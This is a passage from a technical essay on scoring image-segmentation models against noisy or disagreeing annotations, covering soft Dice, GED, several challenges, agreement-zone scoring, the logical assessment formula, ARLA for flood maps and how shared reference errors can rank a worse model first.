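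Many models output a probability for each pixel instead of a mask. *QUBIQ* (Li, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that thresholded both the model's probabilities and the average expert mask at values from 0.1 to 0.9, computed the Dice at each threshold, and averaged the results. In the invented example, the reference is pixels 1 to 24 at thresholds up to 0.6 and pixels 1 to 18 from 0.7 upwards. X scores 0.922 and Y scores 0.952, the same as their means. A model that gave pixels 19 to 24 a probability of 2/3 would score 1.0. It would beat X, whose mask is exactly right, because it would reproduce the sources' disagreement about a shadow.

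### The masks that maximise Dice and pixel accuracy

Even when everyone accepts the same soft reference, the best mask can depend on the score. Suppose all sources mark 18 pixels and 45% of them mark another 10. Pixel accuracy, the share of the sources' pixel labels that a mask matches, is highest when the mask leaves out the 10 pixels, because 55% of the sources left them out. The soft Dice is 2 × 18 / (18 + 22.5) = 0.889 without them and 2 × 22.5 / (28 + 22.5) = 0.891 with them. The best mask therefore has 18 pixels under pixel accuracy and 28 under soft Dice, while the sources marked 22.5 pixels on average.

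*On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* proves that the most accurate mask is never larger than the mask with the best Dice. It also measures the difference in size on two sets of real annotations. In one, five experts outlined pelvic structures in 19 patients, and in the other, four experts outlined lung nodules in 1,018 scans. The table gives the average size of each optimal mask relative to the experts' average.

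| Structure | Most accurate mask | Mask with the best Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prostate | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Seminal vesicles | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Anal canal | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Neurovascular bundles | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| Lung nodules | 1.00 | 1.43 |

The figures for the bladder and prostate are identical because there are only five experts, so the share who mark a given pixel is always a multiple of 0.2. Accuracy's cut-off of 0.5 and the lower cut-off for Dice (half the best attainable score) therefore select different pixels only if the best attainable Dice is 0.8 or lower. Experts agree closely enough on a bladder for the best attainable Dice to exceed 0.8, but not on the thin bundles of nerves and vessels beside the prostate.

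For nodules, the mask with the best Dice was up to four times the experts' average size. This happens when only one of four experts marks a nodule. The average size is then a quarter of the nodule, but marking all of it gives the best Dice, while the most accurate mask is empty. Across nodules, the most accurate masks averaged 1.00 times the experts' average size, with a range from 0 to 2 times.

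A model tuned for Dice can therefore score best on thin or faint structures by drawing them larger than the experts do. Reporting the size of the predicted masks next to their Dice scores makes this visible. *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* also proves that among masks of one fixed size, the same mask maximizes both accuracy and Dice.

### Comparing a spread of masks with a spread of annotations

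Some models produce many different masks for one image, to represent what different experts might draw. Generalised energy distance (GED) compares this spread with the annotators' own. *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025) writes it in three parts:

GED² = 2 × d(model, annotators) − d(model, model) − d(annotators, annotators)

Each d is the average distance between two masks, one drawn from each group, usually measured as 1 − IoU. Subtracting the two within-group terms avoids penalising a model for varying as much as the annotators do. A model that produces each mask as often as the annotators do scores 0, the best possible value.

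Model X always outputs the same mask, so its middle term is 0. Its distance is 0.167 from A and from B and 0.1 from C, an average of 0.144. A and B are each 0.25 away from C, and the average over all nine ordered pairs of annotations, including each mask paired with itself, is 0.111. X's GED² is 2 × 0.144 − 0.111 = 0.178. Y's average distance is 0.083, so its GED² is 0.056. The average distance between annotations is the same for every model, so GED² ranks models that output only one mask in the same order as their mean IoU over the annotations.

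The measure is most useful for real ambiguity. In the mirror example, three of five people include the frame.

| Model's answers | GED² | Mean Dice over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always with the frame | 0.064 | 0.956 |
| Always without the frame | 0.144 | 0.933 |
| With the frame 60% of the time | 0.000 | 0.947 |

A model gets the best mean Dice by always giving the majority's answer. GED² favors a model that gives both readings as often as the annotators do. Such a model is more useful to someone who needs to know that the correct reading is unsettled.

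The same property makes GED a poor choice when the sources copied a mistake. On the invented image, a model would get a perfect score of 0 if it included the shadow in two thirds of its masks and marked pixels 1 to 18 in the rest, although it never produced the right mask. GED cannot distinguish two people who read the image differently from two people who kept the same draft.

GED² values from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on details of the calculation. Excluding self-pairs, in which a mask is compared with itself, lowers X's GED² to 0.122 and Y's to 0. The number of masks sampled from the model also matters. *Latent-to-Latent Flow for Volumetric Stochastic Segmentation* (2026) uses 16. With 16 masks, including self-pairs understates the model's variety by a sixteenth on average, which slightly raises the GED² of a varied model.

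Researchers often report other scores alongside GED. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) adds the thresholded Dice because GED "ignores voxel-level agreement". It also has the model imitate each expert and computes the Dice between the imitation and that expert's mask. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (2026) reports the mean Dice over all pairs of a sampled mask and an annotation, and a "MaxDice" that matches each annotation to the closest of 16 sampled masks. MaxDice ignores the other samples, so a model that drew one mask like A's, one like C's and 14 absurd ones would still get 1.0. It should always appear next to a score that penalises bad samples.

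### Challenges that keep the annotators apart

The QUBIQ competition ran in 2020 and 2021 with 24 teams and covered structures in the brain, kidney, prostate and pancreas. Jun Ma, who won in 2020, trained one network per annotator and averaged their outputs. Ma's average score was 0.812, below the 0.855 of the runner-up, Yanwu Yang, because Ma scored only 0.310 on the kidney. The organisers ranked the teams within each task and averaged the ranks, so one very low score had little effect on Ma's final rank. In 2021, the winning team scored 0.969 on one of the prostate tasks and 0.272 on pancreatic lesions, where no team scored above 0.330.

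For brain tumours, QUBIQ's labels had the same weakness as the masks from A and B. One of the three label sets was the original reference from an earlier competition, and the organisers made the other two by fusing the outputs of the same five programs in two different ways. An error shared by most of these programs could therefore appear in two of the three label sets and get a weight of 2/3 in the average.

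#### CURVAS

*Calibration and Uncertainty for multiRater Volume Assessment in multiorgan Segmentation (CURVAS) challenge* (2025) reports on a 2024 competition. Three radiologists annotated the pancreas, liver and kidneys in 90 CT scans. Seven teams received 20 of the scans for training, and the organisers tested the models on 60 others. They measured Dice only on the voxels where all three radiologists agreed, and used two other scores that treat each radiologist's annotations separately.

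The calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from how often the label is correct. It groups voxels by predicted probability, compares each group's average probability with its share of correct labels, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. CURVAS computed this error against each radiologist and averaged the three results. The volume score fits a bell curve to the three radiologists' organ volumes and measures how far the predicted volume is from that curve. Lower values are better for both measures.

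| Team | Dice on agreed voxels (%) | Calibration error (× 10⁻³) | Volume score (cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedIG | 94.57 | 1.82 | 8.1 |
| PrAEcision | 93.29 | 2.22 | 10.4 |
| BreizhSeg | 92.60 | 1.61 | 12.3 |
| DLAI | 92.72 | 3.90 | 12.6 |
| BCNAIM | 90.52 | 6.21 | 9.7 |
| CAI4CAI | 84.98 | 4.48 | 12.8 |
| PredictED | 85.79 | 6.64 | 25.9 |

MedIG won overall, although it had merged the three annotations with STAPLE before training. This is less surprising given that a calibration error averaged over annotators favours the majority's answer. The average absolute gap to several labels is smallest at their median, which for yes-or-no labels is the majority vote. In the invented example, a model that gives pixels 19 to 24 a probability of 2/3, the share of sources that marked them, has an average calibration error of 0.027. Y, which gives them a probability of 1, has 0.020, and X has 0.033. Computing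 the error once against the soft reference avoids this bias and gives 0 for the model that predicts 2/3, though X still comes last with 0.033.

X and Y get the same volume score. The sources' masks have 24, 24 and 18 pixels, an average of 22, and X, with 20 pixels, and Y, with 24, each differ from that average by 2. Any prediction of 22 pixels would get the best score, wherever those pixels were in the image.

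The three radiologists in CURVAS also corrected the output of the same segmentation program, TotalSegmentator, which the organisers ran on every scan. BreizhSeg, which had the best calibration error, built its model by retraining TotalSegmentator, and PrAEcision used TotalSegmentator's public dataset. All the teams received training labels made by the same correction process. Some of the agreement between the models and the radiologists may therefore come from TotalSegmentator, and scoring against three corrected copies of its output can't show how much.

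#### CURVAS-PDACVI

The next edition, in 2025, moved to a harder target with more annotators. *Assessing Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Vascular Invasion* (2026) introduces its dataset of pancreatic cancer scans, each with five expert annotations. The border between these tumours and nearby blood vessels is ambiguous enough that expert radiologists often disagree. Surgeons need to know how far the tumour involves each vessel before they decide whether to operate, so the organisers compared the predicted and expert distributions of involvement for each of five vessels. This keeps the experts' disagreement about the quantity that affects treatment, whereas a consensus mask would give a single answer for each vessel.

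Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues (2026) presented the winning method in *TwinTrack*. They trained their networks on another pancreatic dataset, PANORAMA, and used the 40 training scans with five annotations only to adjust the output probabilities. The adjustment keeps the voxels in the same order of tumour probability. They compared several targets for this adjustment on 64 test scans.

| Target for adjusting the probabilities | Thresholded Dice | Calibration error |
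|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.553 | 0.0156 |
| One expert's labels | 0.300 | 0.0209 |
| Each expert's labels separately, outputs then averaged | 0.307 | 0.0209 |
| Fraction of experts who marked the voxel | 0.569 | 0.0147 |

Adjusting to the fraction of experts gave a small but statistically significant gain over no adjustment. Averaging five separate adjustments did poorly, which is harder to explain. Kirscher and colleagues show that fitting to all the experts at once amounts to fitting to the fraction, and by nearly the same algebra, averaging five separate fits should give almost the same probabilities. Some other difference between the procedures probably caused most of the drop from 0.569 to 0.307, so the table is weak evidence that the choice of target matters that much.

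According to the CURVAS-PDACVI dataset page, the first of the five annotations for each scan is the PANORAMA segmentation. Networks trained on PANORAMA labels may well agree better with that annotation than with the other four, because they learned the same conventions. Five separate Dice scores could show this, but the thresholded Dice can't because it combines all five annotations.

### Comparing a model with people

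A Dice score of 0.57 may be poor or excellent, depending on how well the annotators agree with one another. The fair way to find out is to leave out one annotator at a time, score both that person and the model against the remaining annotators, and average the results over all the annotators. This takes at least three of them. Here is the calculation for the invented example, with each score averaged over the two remaining sources:

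| Source left out | Scored against | That source | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| B | A and C | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| C | A and B | 0.857 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| Mean | | 0.905 | 0.922 | 0.952 |

Both models score higher than the average annotator. X is exactly right, and a perfect mask will usually agree with annotators better than they agree with each other, because a comparison between two annotators includes the errors of both. Y scores even higher because it makes the same error as A and B. A model that exceeds the agreement between humans may therefore be very accurate or may have learned the annotators' mistakes. The same caution applies to the top models in the *PANTHER challenge report*, which came close to the agreement between readers on diagnostic scans.

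Annotators have an unfair advantage when scored against a consensus that includes their own mask, as does a model that contributes to its own reference. A's Dice with the majority vote of A, B and C is 1.0, but A's average Dice with the other two is 0.929. *Spinal cord grey matter segmentation challenge* is unclear about whether its consensus included the rater being scored. It mentions a leave-one-out procedure but also describes comparing each rater with the majority vote of "all raters". If the vote included the rater, the human scores are too high and the programs look worse by comparison than they should.

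The opposite mistake is to score the model against a better reference than the one used for the annotators. The arithmetic is easier to see with points than with masks, as in *Beyond Segmentation* (Leccardi, Moglia and colleagues, 2026), which located the openings where the two coronary arteries leave the aorta. In the first 500 heart scans, three annotators independently marked each opening, and the reference was the centre of their three markers. The groups of three, drawn from six annotators, changed every 25 scans, so no one person's bias affected the whole dataset evenly. For the other 500 scans, one annotator corrected a model's suggestions, which took about 5 hours instead of 144. The researchers took this dataset's test scans only from the first 500, which avoids testing models on corrected drafts.

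Suppose that a model is exactly as accurate as the annotators and that everyone's errors are independent, with a typical size of 1 in each direction. The expected distances then depend on what we measure them from:

| Comparison | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Model to the centre of all three markers | 1.15 |
| Annotator to the centre of all three markers, including their own | 0.82 |
| Annotator to the centre of the other two markers | 1.22 |
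| Annotator to each of the other two markers | 1.41 |

When three annotators each place a marker and everyone is scored against the centre of all three, the annotators look much better than an equally good model because their own markers pull the centre toward them. If each annotator is instead scored against the centre of the other two markers, while the model is still scored against all three, the model looks better because the centre of two markers is a noisier reference. Leccardi and colleagues measured annotators by their average distance from the other two people and models by their distance from the three-marker centre. Comparing those distances directly would make a model no better than the annotators appear about 18% more accurate. Scoring the model against the same two markers as the annotator removes the difference, and the same holds for consensus masks.

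A human standard also depends on who draws the outlines. *3D Segmentation in the Clinic* (2026), which describes a competition from 2007, set its standard for the liver with outlines by a medical student who had never segmented a liver and didn't know the protocol behind the reference masks. These outlines corresponded to 75 points, and the organisers warned that an accurate segmentation might well score higher. A program that passed 75 had matched a beginner, which is a much weaker result than matching the radiologists who made the reference.

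## Scoring only what the annotations can settle

Most of the procedures so far score a model on every pixel, including those that the annotation sources label differently. An evaluator can instead leave out the disputed pixels, as the CURVAS organisers did for their Dice scores. The remaining pixels, which all sources label the same, form the agreement zone, and scoring inside it counts only errors that contradict every source.

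In the invented example, all three sources mark pixels 1 to 18 and none marks pixels 25 to 100, which leaves pixels 19 to 24 undecided. Model X (pixels 1 to 20) and model Y (pixels 1 to 24) both match the sources on every decided pixel, so both get a Dice score of 1.0. This tie is little help in choosing between X, which is perfect, and Y, which includes a shadow. But it is better than the wrong ranking from majority voting, STAPLE and the averaged Dice score, which all put Y first.

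### What a tie hides

Inside the zone, the Dice score is

Dice = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of agreed object pixels that the model marked, FP the number of agreed background pixels that it marked, and FN the number of agreed object pixels that it missed. The formula leaves out the undecided pixels, so the model's predictions there don't affect its score. The invented example has six undecided pixels, so 64 different masks score 1.0.

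This can produce a wrong ranking even when every label in the zone is correct. Suppose model Z marks pixels 1 to 20 but misses pixel 10. Against the truth, Z scores 0.974 and Y scores 0.909. In the agreement zone, Z drops to 0.971 because every annotator marked pixel 10, while Y still scores 1.0 because its four errors all fall on disputed pixels. Scoring only the zone leaves out the hard pixels, where most of the differences between good models lie.

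It therefore helps to report, along with each model's score, what the model did on the undecided pixels. X marked two of the six and Y marked all six, so they differ only on pixels 21 to 24, and an expert audit could concentrate on those four. The size of the undecided area also matters. Six pixels are 6% of the invented image but 25% of the pixels that anyone marked, and the second figure is more informative because adding empty background doesn't change it.

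Adding sources never enlarges the zone. With specialists D and E on the panel, a majority vote ranks X first, but the zone still excludes pixels 19 to 24 and the models still tie. If the panel included the careless source that marked only pixels 1 to 5, those five pixels would be the whole agreed object, and a model that marked pixels 1 to 10 would score 1.0. In the 23 skin-lesion images from *IMA++* where the annotators' masks don't overlap, there would be no agreed object.

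A shared error is worse because it puts wrong labels in the zone. If C had also marked the shadow but still missed pixels 19 and 20, only those two pixels would be undecided. The agreed object would be pixels 1 to 18 and 21 to 24, and X would score 0.9 and Y 1.0. Wrong labels also enter the zone if A and B are the only sources. They agree on the whole image, so no pixel is undecided and the zone appears free of errors, although it contains four wrong labels.

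### The logical assessment formula

This kind of scoring requires only one reference known to be too wide and one known to be too narrow, not unanimous annotations. Anything outside the wide reference is almost certainly background, and anything inside the narrow one is almost certainly object.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Noisy Labels via One-Step Abductive Multi-Target Learning*, built a score on this idea and called it the logical assessment formula. They were segmenting *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in images of tissue slides, where they considered clean expert masks difficult or impossible to get. If W is the wide reference, N the narrow one and M the model's mask, the formula counts

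LTP = pixels in both M and N (logical true positives)

LFP = pixels in M but outside W (logical false positives)

LFN = pixels in N but not in M (logical false negatives)

and combines them in the usual way:

precision = LTP / (LTP + LFP)

recall = LTP / (LTP + LFN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IoU = LTP / (LTP + LFP + LFN)

On pixels, F1 is the same as Dice. The IoU formula printed in *Validation of the practicability of logical assessment formula* (Yang and Bu, 2024) leaves out LFN, but the IoU values in the paper's results include it.

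If W is everything any source marked and N is what all of them marked, this formula gives exactly the agreement-zone score. But it needs only two references. With A as the wide reference and C as the narrow one, LTP is 18 for both X and Y and the other two counts are 0, so the models tie again.

The references can contain errors, but nearly everything in the narrow one must be object, and the wide one must include nearly all of the object. If A were used as the narrow reference, the four shadow pixels would count as object that X had missed, and X would score 0.909 while Y scored 1.0. Yang and Bu offer proofs that the narrow reference's pixels are most probably object and that everything outside the wide one is most probably background. The proofs assume that the references meet both conditions for the tumour, so they can't establish whether a particular pair does. An evaluator could check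 by measuring the recall of the wide reference and the precision of the narrow one on a few carefully labelled images.

### The breast-tumour test

Yang and Bu tested the formula on tumour segmentation in 256 × 256 pixel patches of breast tissue images, where they could compare its results with more careful labels. The easier task was to find tumour in biopsies taken before treatment, and the harder one was to find remaining tumour in tissue removed by surgery afterwards. Pathologists could make both the wide and narrow references quickly because the wide ones included many healthy areas and the narrow ones left out many tumour areas.

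| | Patches with wide references | Patches with narrow references | Patches with accurate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | 248 | 36 | 158 |
| Harder task | 736 | 358 | 242 |

They trained the same network in twenty ways. Ten used either a baseline or one of nine published methods for learning from inaccurate labels. The other ten combined each of these with one-step abductive multi-target learning (OSAMTL), in which a model learns from several imperfect targets at once. The table gives the average F1 of each group of ten, in percent.

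| | Ten ordinary methods | Same methods with OSAMTL | P-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task, formula | 69.5 | 81.4 | < 0.001 |
| Harder task, accurate labels | 58.3 | 69.4 | < 0.001 |
| Easier task, formula | 78.9 | 78.0 | 0.37 |
| Easier task, accurate labels | 72.9 | 77.8 | < 0.001 |

On the harder task, the formula gave the same winner as the accurate labels and nearly the same gap (11.9 points versus 11.1), although it scored both groups 11 to 12 points too high. On the easier task, it showed no difference, while the accurate labels showed a clear advantage for OSAMTL.

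The win on the harder task may be partly due to how the references were derived. The same derivation produces both OSAMTL's training targets and the references used in the formula, so the OSAMTL models were trained on the kind of reference they were scored against. The accurate labels confirm that OSAMTL was better here, but a project without such labels couldn't rule out that the training had produced the advantage. The "accurate" labels are also uncertain, since Yang and Bu say that the true tumour area is difficult to annotate accurately in both tasks.

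#### Does difficulty explain the failure?

Yang and Bu's explanation is that the formula works on difficult tasks but not on easy ones. This comes from *Logical Assessment Formula and Its Principles for Evaluations with Inaccurate Ground-Truth Labels* (Yang, 2021), which argues that low scores from the formula reasonably show which method is better and high scores don't. The paper gives no number for "low" or "high", and the breast-tumour scores don't suggest one, because the OSAMTL group's 81.4 on the harder task, where the formula worked, is higher than either group's score on the easier task, where it failed.

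Yang and Bu relied on pathologists to say which of their two tasks was harder. They call judging the difficulty of a new task an unsolved problem, so nobody can yet say in advance whether to trust the formula. *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (Yang, 2026) announces an algorithm that estimates difficulty from the imperfect references themselves, but leaves the details to a separate document.

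The error counts suggest a more specific explanation. The next table shows how adding OSAMTL to the ten methods changed the average numbers of false positives and false negatives. The counts are in pixels and appear to be averages per patch.

| | Change in false positives | Change in false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task, accurate labels | −10,900 | +1,000 |
| Harder task, formula | −5,600 | −600 |
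| Easier task, accurate labels | −8,200 | +2,700 |
| Easier task, formula | −2,600 | +2,000 |

OSAMTL makes the models mark less tissue. On the easier task, this removed many false positives but added some misses, which was a net improvement when scored against the accurate labels. The formula captured less than a third of the drop in false positives but almost three quarters of the rise in misses, probably because much of the tissue that the ordinary methods wrongly marked lay inside the wide reference, where the formula doesn't count false positives. On the harder task, false positives fell sharply and misses barely changed, so there was little trade-off to misjudge. The comparison is rough because the accurate labels and the two kinds of reference cover different patches, but the pattern is strong.

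If this is right, difficulty matters less than whether the models err in opposite directions, which is easier to check because it needs no accurate labels. When one model has fewer logical false positives than another and no more logical false negatives, the formula probably ranks them correctly. When it has fewer of one and more of the other, F1 depends on how loosely the wide reference is drawn, and the evaluator should treat the models as unranked. This rule fits both tasks, but there are only two to test it on.

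Within each group, the formula ordered the methods about equally well on both tasks. The rank correlation between its ranking and the ranking from the accurate labels (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.49 for the ordinary methods and 0.81 for the OSAMTL versions on the harder task, and 0.61 and 0.58 on the easier one. These figures are imprecise, with ten methods in each group, but I see no sign in them that the formula stops working on easy images.

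### Are unanimous labels reliable?

Yang has since extended the formula to any number of references, in the same 2026 paper that compares averaging Dice scores with averaging the references. One version merges the references into a single target with three values:

1 if every reference says yes

0 if every reference says no

0.5 otherwise

A prediction scores 1 where it satisfies all references, 0 where it violates all of them and 0.5 where they are split. Yang leaves segmentation to future work, but the rule is easy to apply to the pixels of the invented image. X and Y each agree with all three sources on 94 pixels and get half a point for each of the other six, so both score 0.97. A model that marked nothing would score 0.79, because this version counts empty background as correct, while Dice inside the agreement zone would give that model 0.

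Yang claims that the values 1 and 0 are "reliable", meaning that they always match the true target, and that the three-valued target risks "no misjudgment", only undecided cases. This holds if, for every pixel, at least one reference is right, but the method doesn't guarantee that. Yang also proposes generating the references with existing AI models and accepts that together they will contain some noise. Models trained on the same data can easily produce the same noise in the same place. Yang reports no experiment that tests the reliability claim.

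The table shows how much depends on whether the sources' errors are independent. It uses the two cases from the earlier comparison of voters, where each source is wrong on 10% of pixels and either makes all its errors independently or shares half of them with every other source.

| Sources | Independent errors: share of pixels in the zone | Independent errors: wrong labels in the zone | Shared errors: share of pixels in the zone | Shared errors: wrong labels in the zone |
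|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.14% | 86% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.002% | 77% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 48% | 0.00002% | 70% | 7.1% |

When the errors are independent, Yang's claim is nearly true, and each extra source brings it closer to the truth. When the errors are shared, each extra source makes the agreement zone less accurate. It moves some correctly labelled pixels into the undecided group by mislabelling them, while the pixels that every source gets wrong stay in the zone. The zone is also larger when errors are shared than when they are independent, so a large agreement zone is not a sign that its labels are right.

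The bicycle-lane experiment in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* is an extreme example of a score that can't reveal an error shared by all the references. Yang trained the model on a set of imperfect references and used the logical assessment formula to score it against the same set. After 620 passes through the training data, the IoU reached 1.0. This shows the model had learned the references, but the IoU would also have reached 1.0 if they had all wrongly included the kerb.

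### Tolerance bands at the boundary

Agreement zones need several sources, and the logical assessment formula needs at least two. With only one reference or a single consensus mask, an evaluator can still use a tolerance band, which excludes all pixels within a chosen distance of the boundary from scoring, on the assumption that annotators make most of their errors there.

If the reference is the majority vote of A, B and C (pixels 1 to 24) and the pixels lie in a row, a band of two pixels on each side of the boundary excludes pixels 23 to 26. X still scores lower (0.952 against 1.0) because it misses pixels 21 and 22, which are in the reference. A band of four pixels on each side excludes pixels 21 to 28, and the models tie. The band has to be as wide as the largest error in the reference, but one wide enough to cover the shadow also excludes the errors of a model that draws the object four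 pixels too large.

The agreement zone is computed from the annotations, whereas the band's width has to be assumed. A band excludes pixels along the whole boundary, even at sharp edges where all the annotators agree. It also removes a larger share of small objects. A band extending four pixels on each side of the boundary removes every pixel of a blood vessel eight pixels wide, so a model that missed the vessel entirely would not be penalized. A band around the reference's edge also doesn't help when the reference omits an object entirely.

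### Coarsening the reference and the prediction

The flood maps in Randall and Heisenberg's work had errors harder to handle than fuzzy edges. They missed water under clouds, and they included some flooded forest but left out similar forest nearby. Randall and Heisenberg's method, adaptive resolution label aggregation (ARLA), scores the whole image, but in less detail.

ARLA divides the reference into a grid of equal tiles. If the share of object pixels in a tile reaches a threshold, the whole tile becomes object, and otherwise it becomes background. The evaluator converts the model's prediction with the same grid and threshold, then computes the usual scores on the two coarse maps. With several classes, each tile takes its most frequent class. The model needs no retraining, and it loses no score where its edges match the reference, because identical pixels always give identical tiles.

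In the invented example, with the majority vote as the reference and tiles of ten pixels, the shadow fills 40% of the third tile. At a threshold of 50%, the tile becomes background, and X and Y both score 1.0. At a threshold of 5%, it becomes object, and X scores 0.8, down from 0.909 at full resolution, while Y scores 1.0. Randall and Heisenberg mostly used thresholds between 1% and 5%, which fill in the gaps left by annotators who missed water. Thresholds that low suit references that leave things out, but they enlarge the error when references include too much.

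#### Two small examples with a known answer

Randall and Heisenberg compared ARLA with a tolerance band and with a soft label that fades from 1 to 0.5 towards the edge. They used two small flood maps, one with inconsistently labelled forest and one with missing water under cloud. The predictions were synthetic, and each map had a corrected label. The table gives the model's precision, the share of predicted water that the label also shows as water. A good method should give a precision close to that measured against the corrected label.

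| | Corrected label | Tolerance band | Soft label | ARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.760 | 0.938 |
| Cloud | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.618 | 0.981 |

ARLA came closest both times, but it beat the tolerance band by only 0.007 and 0.002. Randall and Heisenberg argue that the band's good result is misleading because the band had to be so wide that little of the map remained, and in the forest example it hid almost all of the model's real error. Their objection is fair, but ARLA's scores could also be close to the right number for the wrong reason.

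Randall and Heisenberg matched the settings of all three methods to the size of the labelling error, which they could do only because they knew where the error was. ARLA, for instance, used a grid of 13 × 13 tiles for the forest and 20 × 20 for the cloud. They acknowledge that someone with an unreliable map and no corrected version doesn't know the size of the error, and suggest reporting scores at several resolutions in that case. They also plan a larger benchmark and a standard way to choose the grid.

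#### The Italian flood

Randall and Heisenberg's main example is the flood of May 2023 in Emilia-Romagna in northern Italy. The model predicts where water will stand from rainfall, terrain and similar information. It doesn't use the satellite image, so it can predict water where clouds hid it from the annotators. For this map they used the coarsest setting, in which each patch of 256 × 256 pixels becomes a single tile. Each pixel is 10 metres wide, so a tile is a square 2.56 kilometres wide. A tile counts as flooded if at least 2.5% of its area is flooded.

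| | Full resolution | One label per 2.56 km square |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The recall of 0.46 is unpublished and follows from the precision and F1 if both come from the same pixels. Randall and Heisenberg conclude that the coarse scores changed the diagnosis, because the model seemed to predict too much flooding at full resolution but turned out to predict too little after coarsening. But a recall of 0.46 would mean that the model already missed slightly more labelled water than it wrongly added at full resolution, so coarsening would have made an existing pattern clearer without reversing it.

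It is unclear whether 0.80 is nearer the truth than 0.52. The 0.52 is very likely too low, since the satellite image shows heavy cloud over an area where the model predicted water and the map had none. But there is no corrected map of this flood, so nobody can say how much too low. The two numbers also measure different things, since 0.52 is the precision for which ground is under water and 0.80 is the precision for which squares contain at least 16 hectares of water. If the map shows water in the north of a square and the model puts it all in the south, the precision there is 0 at full resolution and 1 after coarsening.

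Coarsening can raise any model's score in this way, even a useless one's. Suppose a flood covers 20% of the pixels in a region but reaches the threshold in 60% of the squares. A map that predicts water everywhere then has a precision of 0.20 at full resolution and 0.60 after coarsening. This gain is larger than the flood model's and has nothing to do with clouds. Randall and Heisenberg report that the flood model's F1 varied between 0.5 and 0.7 and followed a smooth power law as the resolution changed. If coarsening mainly removed labelling errors of a certain size, one might expect the curve to level off once the squares were larger than those errors.

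An evaluator can check a score by putting a trivial prediction, such as water everywhere or water on all low ground, through the same coarsening and reporting how far the model beats it at each resolution. A more direct test needs a flood with a cloudless satellite image. The evaluator cuts cloud-shaped holes in its map, scores several models against the damaged map at each setting, and sees which setting gives the same ranking as the intact map. Randall and Heisenberg scored only one model on the Italian flood, so it isn't known whether ARLA ranks models better than the plain score does.

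The coarse score can be the right one for a flood forecast, however precise the labels are. Randall and Heisenberg point out that the forecast must first show whether a region will flood at all, and a resolution of 2.56 kilometres may be precise enough for that. A coarse score would not help a surgeon who needs to know where a tumour ends.

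## How shared errors can put the worse model first

Most of the procedures so far have ranked model Y above the perfect model X because two of the three annotation sources made the same mistake as Y. For images with two classes, a short calculation shows that much less shared error is enough to put the worse model first.

### The measured error

Suppose that every pixel is either object or background. A model mislabels a share m of the pixels, the reference mislabels a share e, and both mislabel a share c. The evaluator counts an error wherever the two differ, which happens where only the model is wrong (m − c) and where only the reference is wrong (e − c). Where both are wrong they give the same label, because there are only two, so the evaluator counts the pixel as correct. Adding up gives

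measured error = m + e − 2c

With the majority vote of A, B and C as the reference, e is 0.04 because of the four shadow pixels. X has m = 0 and c = 0, so its measured error is 0.04. Y has m = 0.04 and c = 0.04, so its measured error is 0.

If the errors of the model and the reference are independent, c is m × e on average, and the formula becomes

measured error = e + (1 − 2e) × m

Every model then gets the same penalty e, and its true error is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If e is 0.05, a true gap of 2 points between two models is measured as 1.8 points. Their expected order stays the same as long as the reference is right on more than half of the pixels, so independent errors only make close models harder to tell apart.

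### When the worse model wins

This pattern does not hold when errors are shared. In one example, the reference is wrong on 5% of the pixels, and model G is truly better than model H.

| | True error m | Error shared with the reference c | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, independent errors | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.086 |
| H, independent errors | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0.104 |
| H, half of its errors shared | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.050 |

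Subtracting one measured error from the other gives the condition under which H comes first:

c_H − c_G > (m_H − m_G) / 2

The worse model ranks first when its extra overlap with the reference's errors is more than half of its extra true error. Here H has 0.02 more true error than G, so it needs more than 0.01 of extra overlap, and it has 0.028. H would tie with G if it repeated 24% of the reference's errors, compared with the 6% it would repeat by chance.

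The reference's error rate e drops out of the condition, but it limits how much worse the first-ranked model can be, because a model can't share more errors than the reference contains. Shared errors can hide a true gap of up to 2e, so with a reference that is wrong on 5% of the pixels, a model can be almost 10 points worse and still come first. A measured gap of more than 2e proves the order without any assumption about independence, but good models seldom differ by that much.

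A perfect model would have the same measured error as H, 0.05. If H shared slightly more than half of its errors with the reference, it would score better than a perfect model, just as Y scores better than X.

A reference can be very accurate overall and still rank two good models incorrectly. To see why, it can help to look only at the pixels where the models disagree. With two classes, exactly one model is right on each such pixel, and the reference determines which one gets the credit. X and Y disagree on four pixels, and the reference is wrong on all four, although it is right on 96% of the image.

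With three or more classes, the model and the reference can both be wrong about a pixel and still disagree. If s is the share of pixels on which they make the same wrong choice, the measured error is m + e − c − s. A shared error counts as agreement only when both labels are the same, so a model that calls a haemorrhage a microaneurysm is still marked wrong if the reference labels the spot healthy.

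### Why Dice follows the rule only roughly

The Dice score can be written as

Dice = 1 − (pixels on which the two masks differ) / (sum of the two mask sizes)

The error formula describes the numerator of this fraction, but the denominator depends on how many pixels the model marks. If two models differ from the reference on the same number of pixels but one marks more pixels than the other, their Dice scores will differ.

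As a result, Dice can reverse a ranking even when the errors are independent. Suppose an object fills 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image, and the reference mislabels 5% of all pixels at random, so on average it marks 95 object pixels and 45 background pixels as object. A tight model misses 10 object pixels and makes no other error. A wide model marks the whole object and 12 background pixels.

| | Tight model | Wide model |
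|---|---|---|
| True error | 1.0% | 1.2% |
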